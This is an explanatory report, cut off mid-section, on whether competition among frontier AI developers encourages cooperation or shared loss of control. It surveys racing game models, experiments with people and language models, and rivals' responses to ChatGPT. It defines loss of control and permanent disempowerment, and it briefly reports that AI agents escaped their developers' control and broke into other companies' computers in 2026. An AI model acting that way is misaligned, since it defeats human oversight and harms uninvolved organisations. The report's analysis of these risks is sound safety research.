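# Whether competition among frontier AI developers leads to cooperation or to a shared loss of control

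## Why rival AI developers are exposed to each other's failures

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 three American companies lead the field: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and xAI (SpaceXAI in some sources) follow in the United States, as do Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. These companies compete for the same customers, researchers and computer chips, but a serious failure of one company's system could harm its rivals and many people who never dealt with any of them. Each company therefore has a reason to want the others to be careful and a reason to move faster than they do. Which reason is stronger depends mostly on how much a company gains by leading, how much a disaster would hurt the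 companies themselves, and what each company expects of the others.

### How close the developers are

The three leading developers all released new flagship models in November 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Artificial Analysis scores models on its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). GPT-6.2 Astra came second, with Gemini 4 Carbon behind it at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's best model was now five points from the top, down from eight three weeks earlier, when the current version of the index launched (Artificial Analysis,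 2026).

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI.

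Because that count is of models, it overstates how often one company displaced another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company was in front for more than six months. Epoch also ignores statistical significance when it names a leader. At the end of the period, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, but both scores have margins of error of several points. By October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, and Google was closer to it than at any time since February.

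The order also depends on the test. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found OpenAI's September model ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in programming. Users who vote on anonymous answers at the website Arena prefer other models. In the ranking for the week to 22 November, which the Chinese news site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces, Google has the first three places, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the fifth, and OpenAI has none in the top ten. Two or three companies can each claim to be ahead, but none of them has much reason to feel secure in that position.

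Developers behind the frontier trail it by months. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In a separate comparison, it found that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The size of the gap also depends on the measure used. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world on an older version of its index, three points behind the leader. These gaps roughly limit how long the American leaders could slow down without the others catching up. If the other developers kept their pace, a joint six-month pause by the leaders would use up most of their average lead over China.

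### What a short lead is worth

Even when the leader is only seven weeks ahead, developers have a financial reason to stay within the leading group, where customers pay for the best available model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion largely to coding and to work by agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. It also describes the fear that the leaders' profit margins will collapse if cheaper open models do the same work well enough. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word), against $4.50 for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. That gap gives some idea of what is at stake, though part of it may reflect what the larger models cost to run.

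A developer can also keep some of the advantages of a lead after rivals overtake it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists the usual advantages of a first mover: customers who would find it costly to switch, and early access to chips, data and skilled people while these are scarce. Skilled people have become very expensive to hire. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the package of over $200 million that Meta used to hire a single researcher away from Apple.

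There is a decent case that all this is overstated. Askell and her co-authors concede that late entrants often do better, because they can learn from the front-runner's research and wait for the rules to settle. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's lead over other models has shrunk from 26% to 6%, this is no longer a winner-take-all market. Ranking first on an index also does not mean a model can do a customer's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

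DeLong may well be right about the size of the prize, but a thin lead also discourages caution, because when rivals are nearly level, a little extra speed is enough to pass one of them. Askell and colleagues therefore expect close front-runners to find cooperation harder. They add that the race needs no end point, since competing to stay ahead indefinitely creates the same pressure.

### Loss of control as a shared hazard

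Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The systems need not be malicious or conscious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the underlying problem as a gap between AI systems' ability to do consequential things and the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens when AI capability grows faster than institutions' ability to control it. Neither has an agreed unit, so the gap is a way of thinking about the problem rather than a measurement, and it may widen and still leave a safe margin. Competition affects both, because a firm in a hurry adds capability sooner and has less time to build the means of control.

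The most extreme outcome is permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. Most failures would stop well short of that. A local failure becomes a catastrophe only if it spreads and attempts to stop it fail, and the result is permanent only if recovery fails too. Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each of these steps, which seems right. A firm can suffer badly from a rival's failure at a much earlier stage.

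A shared hazard is a risk that one developer creates but that also threatens its rivals, its partners and the public. The harm can reach rivals in several ways. An agent that escapes its developer's control may break into other companies' computers, as agents did in several incidents in 2026. If a government responds to one company's accident with strict rules, it is likely to apply them to the whole industry. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers cannot judge for themselves how safe a complex model is, so they may buy less from careful and careless developers alike.

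### Two firms and one disaster

A small example shows how such a hazard changes the incentives. Two firms each choose whether to go fast or hold back to finish their safety work. If both choose the same speed, each earns 5. If one is faster, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. The chance of a disaster is zero when both hold back, 15% when one goes fast and 20% when both do. A disaster costs each firm L, whichever caused it. A firm's expected payoff is its earnings minus the chance of disaster times L, so a firm that goes fast alone expects 8 − 0.15L.

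| | L = 10 | L = 40 | L = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 each | 5 each | 5 each |
| One goes fast: payoff of the fast firm | 6.5 | 2 | −4 |
| One goes fast: payoff of the slow firm | 0.5 | −4 | −10 |
| Both go fast | 3 each | −3 each | −11 each |
| Type of situation | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint is always better |

When L is 10, each firm does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 6.5 rather than 5 if the rival holds back, and 3 rather than 0.5 if the rival goes fast. Both firms therefore go fast and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise to hold back does little to prevent this outcome, because each firm gains by breaking the promise even when it is certain the other will keep its word. In AI the result is a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety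 work because it expects its rivals to do so.

At L = 40, each firm does best by matching the other. If its rival holds back, a firm gets 5 by holding back too and 2 by going fast. If its rival goes fast, it gets −4 by holding back and −3 by going fast. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Both firms may end up holding back or both may end up going fast, depending on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a firm should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 25% likely to do the same. At L = 30, that threshold rises to 50%.

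At L = 80, restraint is the better choice even against a rival that races, with a payoff of −10 compared with −11 for racing. Racing stops being the better choice at L = 20 if the rival shows restraint and at L = 60 if the rival races.

In the wide range between those two values, a firm may dread the disaster and race anyway, because the first firm to speed up creates most of the danger. Once it has done so, the chance of disaster is at least 15% whatever the second firm does. By joining in, the second firm adds only 5 percentage points to that risk and wins back 3 in earnings. Fear of a shared disaster does not end a race by itself, but it turns a race that promises cannot stop into one that a believable promise might stop.

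The example leaves out harm to the public, because L covers only what a firm itself stands to lose, which cannot exceed what it owns. If a disaster also cost outsiders 1,000, two racing firms would impose an expected loss of 200 on everyone else, but the numbers in the table would stay the same. Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her co-authors think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market have made these firms bear more of the cost of failure, which is equivalent to raising L in the example.

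Real AI races also involve more than two developers. If a single firm refuses to slow down, much of the danger can remain, so each of the others reduces the risk less by holding back.

Disagreement about the risk may be the most damaging omission. Suppose both firms face L = 40, but the second believes the chances of disaster are only a quarter of those given above. Its expected payoffs are then those in the column for L = 10, so it goes fast whatever the first firm does. If the first firm knows this, it does better to go fast too (−3 instead of −4), so the second firm's optimism draws both into a race that the first would have preferred to avoid.

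Some of the simplifications make the prospects for restraint look worse than they are. In practice, companies interact repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and punish its absence. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt, but they also warn that very rapid progress could leave too little time for repeated interaction to have this effect. Another simplification makes restraint look more attractive, because it assumes that the two firms always earn 10 between them, whereas in practice speed might enlarge the market.

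### What makes cooperation likelier

By cooperation Askell and her co-authors mean that a firm keeps up an acceptable level of safety work on the understanding that others will do likewise. The firms can go on competing in everything else. Let *p* be the probability a firm gives to its rival's cooperation. Let *a* be its payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it alone defects and *d* when both defect. Cooperation is rational when

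*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Each of the five terms gives one factor that favours cooperation. The examples in the table are illustrations, not cases from the paper.

| Factor | What helps | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | A higher *p* | A firm lets outside inspectors watch its tests, so rivals need not take its word |
| Shared Upside | A higher *a* | Hospitals that had avoided AI start to buy from both firms once both meet a common safety standard |
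| Low Exposure | A smaller loss at *b* | Customers on yearly contracts stay with a firm that delays a release by a month |
| Low Advantage | A lower *c* | Large buyers refuse any model that has not passed an outside test, so skipping the test wins few sales |
| Shared Downside | A lower *d* | Both firms expect a government to suspend their licences if either causes an accident |

The factors affect one another. If a firm can show that it has little to gain from defecting, its rivals have reason to trust it more, which makes them more likely to show restraint themselves. Conversely, one visible breach can lower trust on every side and make restraint less likely. All of this assumes that a firm can tell whether its rival is cooperating, which Askell and colleagues admit may be unclear in practice.

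Some forms of cooperation expose a firm far more than others. Felstead lists joint safety testing, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power for safety work, and pausing by agreement when a model crosses a danger threshold. A firm that shares an incident report and gets nothing back loses little beyond some embarrassment, but one that pauses alone for two months could lose its lead, because the median model stays at the top of Epoch's index for less time than that.

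## What formal models and experiments say about racing

Researchers have built models that extend the example of two firms with two speeds to include repeated dealings, additional rivals and the choice of how much safety work to do. Some have also had people and language models play a simplified AI race. In all the models, competition can lead self-interested firms to take risks that they would all rather avoid. The results conflict on whether it helps when firms know how far along their rivals are, and on how much one firm can achieve by slowing down alone.

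### How much safety a leader can afford

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

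A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's win. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the capabilities of all the others, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. The leader gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so it would like to spend its advantage on safety. But the more careful it is, the easier it becomes for the runner-up to overtake by cutting its own precautions. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has two options:

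- It can stay behind. The leader's AI then succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up.
- It can overtake. Because it starts with *D* less capability, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about *s* − *D*.

Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore set safety as high as *D*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule.

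With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose safety of up to 0.4 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it gains nothing by trying. If the leader chose safety of 0.6, the runner-up would get 0.3 by staying behind and 0.4 by overtaking. With enmity of 1, the same lead allows safety of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity were 0.2 or lower, the leader could be completely safe.

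The leader wins in all of these cases but still runs an enormous risk because of what the runner-up could do. A very small lead would leave almost no room for safety. That result is bleak because the leading developers are now only weeks apart, but it holds only if the race has a finish line and the winner takes everything.

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what they know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

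| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

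Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Part of the reason is that a team that discovers a narrow lead cuts its safety, while one that discovers a huge lead cannot raise its safety above the maximum of 1. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity. Knowing everyone's can be safer when both *µ* and enmity are low.

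*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) shows how much results about racing depend on the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. In its model, a lead only improves a team's chance of winning, and "decisiveness" is the strength of that effect. When teams learn their rivals' capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut corners if they are close together. Making capabilities public is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability only when decisiveness is high. Today's market looks like a race of low decisiveness, because the lead changes often and several companies earn money. That could change if one developer achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do the same, and gained a permanent lead.

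### When slowing down can pay

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate *g*, slower than the capability of a racing firm.

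There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard, meaning the rate at which a disaster occurs if none has happened yet, rises or stays the same as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. During a pause, existing systems above the threshold remain dangerous until it rises to their level of capability.

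A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at the lower rate *β* with its rival's, so both profit when they advance together. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both keep exactly to the threshold, which is pacing in this model, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to the growth of each firm's profit, in exchange for exposure to disaster. With a constant hazard above the threshold and a discount rate *r*, the two paths are worth the following, as multiples of the initial rate of profit:

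joint pacing = 1 / [*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)]

joint racing = 1 / [*r* − (*α* − *β*) + hazard]

Racing is worth more if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the lower of two cutoffs. When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. By slowing to the pace of the threshold, the leader avoids danger until its rival catches up. Slowing reduces the growth of the leader's profit by (1 − *g*)*α*, which is more than the lower cutoff because the rival keeps advancing while the leader slows. If the hazard is above that level, even this temporary safety is worth the lost growth.

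For *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level on the threshold cannot sustain pacing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing by both firms is not |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. The equilibria considered here depend only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, not on past promises. Even if firms can punish past behaviour, they still race rather than pace themselves when the hazard is low and they discount the future heavily enough.

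The middle range is again an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate it with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Two firms that start level each get a payoff of 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that never stops racing gets 0.345 if it races at once and 0.340 if it slows down, lets the rival catch up and then resumes racing. Slowing down therefore lowers the leader's payoff, but only by about 1.5%.

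If the rival instead also slows down after catching up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. The leader should therefore try slowing down if it thinks its rival is at least 17% likely to follow. These parameters are illustrative, and a firm with a larger lead would have more to lose, but a small lead may be worth risking for the chance that a rival cooperates.

Two problems complicate any plan based on the pacing equilibrium. First, the follower races until it draws level, so the leader has to give up its lead, which developers who believe they are the most responsible will find hard to accept. Second, once the leading systems are far above the threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because a pause would sacrifice a great deal of growth while the existing danger continued.

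Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as quickly as the firms can. Pacing still requires each firm to believe that the other will slow down.

### Why knowledge of rivals can hurt or help

Developers have internal models that outsiders have not seen. To model this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to make money and create danger. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the rival responds.

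Joint pacing fails at low hazard, however short the lag before firms see each other's progress, but can survive any lag at high hazard. In the middle range, if the hazard also stays below the upper cutoff at every distance, joint pacing survives only when the lag is no longer than a limit *L\**. With the parameters above, this limit is about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. So when a disaster is less likely, firms need to see each other's progress much sooner for restraint to hold.

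An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, can shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an organisation such as METR, which tests frontier models, could track internal research this way. They assume that undeployed models create no danger, which probably makes secrecy look less harmful than it is, since a developer can lose control of a model before releasing it.

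*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, finds that openness makes matters worse. Its result differs from that of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* because the two models differ in what a firm learns and what it can do next. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team learns how capable its rivals are and then makes a single choice. Learning that a rival is close gives the team a reason to cut safety, and no team can respond to the others' choices. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm learns whether its rival is still holding back and can change its own speed in response. The threat of that response makes secret racing less attractive.

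In practice, an evaluator who confirms that two developers are keeping to an agreed pace may also reveal that they are almost level. That information should help while there is time to react but could hurt in a final sprint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion with a different model, in which verification slows the race during development but makes it less stable in the final "breakout" stage.

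### Racing at an expected loss

Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows for more. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

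There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and there are so many competitors that the chance of catastrophe is 50% whether or not this firm joins the race. Staying out has an expected value of −50. If joining brings a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 60, its expected value is −44, so the firm prefers to race even though it expects to lose heavily. The same reasoning applied to the second firm in the earlier two-firm example, which added little to a danger that already existed.

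*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the term "suicide region" for a similar situation, in which firms also invest and deploy as quickly as they can despite an expected loss. The result applies to races where the winner gets a very large prize and anyone who comes later gets little, which is a strong assumption to make about AI. In the same model, well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential.

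Work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also complicates the idea of limiting computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources may make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work alongside its research. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that the researchers also see merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed, since it could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

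They are also fairly optimistic about commitments. If one firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Much depends on whether the commitment is convincing, because rivals can't rely much on a public promise that the firm can drop next month. Their model also offers an explanation for why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep building it. Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm's request for regulation can therefore be both sincere and in its own interest.

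### How much of the race comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of a commercial prize from the effect of a shared risk of catastrophe. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three hope to gain. If they avoid one, a single company wins the prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning.

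Delay gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. It also means more months of exposure to systems that are already dangerous, so it is not automatically beneficial. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the hazard before a company would accept it. With *N* companies, the required reduction is

*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. In the calibration, *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5.

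| Reason to resist a month of delay | Required hazard reduction |
|---|---|
| Discounting: later income is worth less | 0.25% a month |
| Hazard externality: one company's delay removes only its own share of the danger | 0.50% a month |
| Contest: delay worsens the company's chance of the prize | 7.5% a month |
| Total, rounded | 8.3% a month |

The second row follows from the first. When only one of three equal companies slows down, the total hazard falls by a third as much as when all three do. The company therefore requires three times the reduction, or 0.75% instead of 0.25%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, only the first row applies, because the hazard falls by the full amount and no company falls behind.

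The calibrated outcomes are far apart:

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
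| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These numbers call for caution because they depend on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research and set *κ* to match. The 7.5% in the contest row is therefore the part that the other two rows do not explain. Gan acknowledges this, and also reports using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checking the output. An independent replication would be useful.

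The contest's share of the gap between 75% and 6% depends on which factor is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The average is 65%. The two forces amplify each other because a company that ignores most of the harm it causes finds every private reward for speed more tempting.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule reduces the risk to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of *κ* makes racing companies choose the assumed 50% share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%, but argues that a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than those general estimates suggest.

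The common rule is also drastic. For almost six years, it gives capability research only 0.06% of computing power, which is close to stopping it. The version with at most a year of delay seems much more realistic. In this model, that delay is still worthwhile, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

If one company adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is roughly a quarter of what the common rule achieves. But when the prize is small compared with the companies' other expected gains, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that one firm's restraint can spread, but Gan's results suggest it may not spread far.

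Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord would not slow the race, because each company could still choose its speed and would gain as much as before from going faster. The audits could still make companies do more safety work. If all three raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Part of the benefit would be lost because the companies would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The same safety effort under a common rule on speed would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

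This assessment may undervalue audits because Gan counts only their effect on safety work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an evaluator can also make restraint possible by revealing a rival's progress. However, the Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so it may not provide that information.

In Gan's model, the incentive to race would also disappear without a common rule if every company published its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, and each would take account of all the danger its research added. The companies would slow to the coordinated pace without an agreement on speed. In reality, companies would keep some research private and publish the rest late. Foreign developers would also benefit from whatever the companies published, an effect Gan leaves out.

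### What people do in a simulated race

Models of this kind assume that firms calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired human participants, who repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later round, so players could not know which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds.

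In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the game for language models and gave its payoffs in full. In each round, a Safe player earns 1.0 against a Safe opponent and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe player earns 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2.0 against an Unsafe one. The player who has moved furthest at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

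Only a winner or tied winners can suffer a setback, and only at the end. Their chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe. A setback wipes out everything a player has earned, including the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

For a race of exactly nine rounds, these rules give the following expected payoffs:

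| Player's choices and opponent's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe once against always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, racing makes sense even for the pair as a whole. At 60% and 90%, a player who must stick to one choice throughout does best by matching the opponent, as in an assurance game. The bottom row shows why restraint is still hard to maintain. A single Unsafe move takes the whole prize from an opponent who never responds, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback even in the riskiest treatment. The game is therefore highly decisive in Emery and colleagues' sense.

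In a comparison planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people played more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. Unsafe choices were common in all three treatments.

The clearest other pattern, in 2,888 decisions made by 338 participants in 172 pairs from the second round onwards, was that players responded to their opponents' moves. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (regression coefficients of 0.607 and 0.640). For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, that raises the probability of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later,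 though this link was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (a coefficient of −0.296, *p* = 0.048). Without adjusting for the player's opening move, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). The effect also depended on the player's own last move. After an Unsafe move against a Safe opponent, the coefficients add up to +0.17, so players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. These patterns come from analyses done after the planned tests had failed, so a new experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

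To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When selection for success was strong, the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10% was to always play Unsafe. At 60%, it was to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it was to open with Safe and then copy. But the version that best matched the human data had much more randomness and only weak selection for success, so it only modestly supports the idea that people were following these strategies.

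In this game, a player's Unsafe choices put only that player at risk, and a player who finishes behind faces no setback. The experiment therefore tests the fear of falling behind and the tendency to speed up when a rival does. It cannot show whether people would hold back if a single mistake could ruin everyone, as it could in most of the models above. The players also had no board, investors or years of dealings with their rival.

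### The same race with language models

Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues tested seven language-model endpoints, the specific versions that a provider makes available, in races with two to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they gave them 41 short comprehension tests on the rules, the state of the race and the calculation of payoffs.

Models that could recite the rules well sometimes failed to keep track of the race or work out an expected payoff. Some also changed their later choices when the researchers did the arithmetic for them or relabeled the two options, although the game had not changed. A model that picks Unsafe may therefore be reacting to the wording or to its own arithmetic mistake, so its choice is poor evidence of how it would weigh speed against safety elsewhere.

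The language models differed in how they played, and even two that chose Unsafe about equally often overall could respond quite differently to an opponent's moves or to falling behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, whereas in the formal models of Bueno de Mesquita and Gan a larger field makes the race more dangerous. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models, prompts and settings they tested. The human experiment is a better guide than this one to how companies behave, but it leaves out the risk of a shared disaster.

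## The launch of ChatGPT and how rivals responded

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About ten weeks later, Google and Microsoft announced their own chatbots within a day of each other. ChatGPT's success clearly changed what Google was willing to release. It is harder to establish that competition also shortens safety work, as the formal models predict, and most of the evidence comes from 2025 and 2026.

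### What each company had held back

Google had already shown LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in 2021, but had kept it away from most of the public. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, said that Google ran more "reputational risk" from wrong answers than a small startup and therefore moved more cautiously, according to a CNBC report reproduced on Slashdot. Bad answers could damage Google's search business, while OpenAI had no such business.

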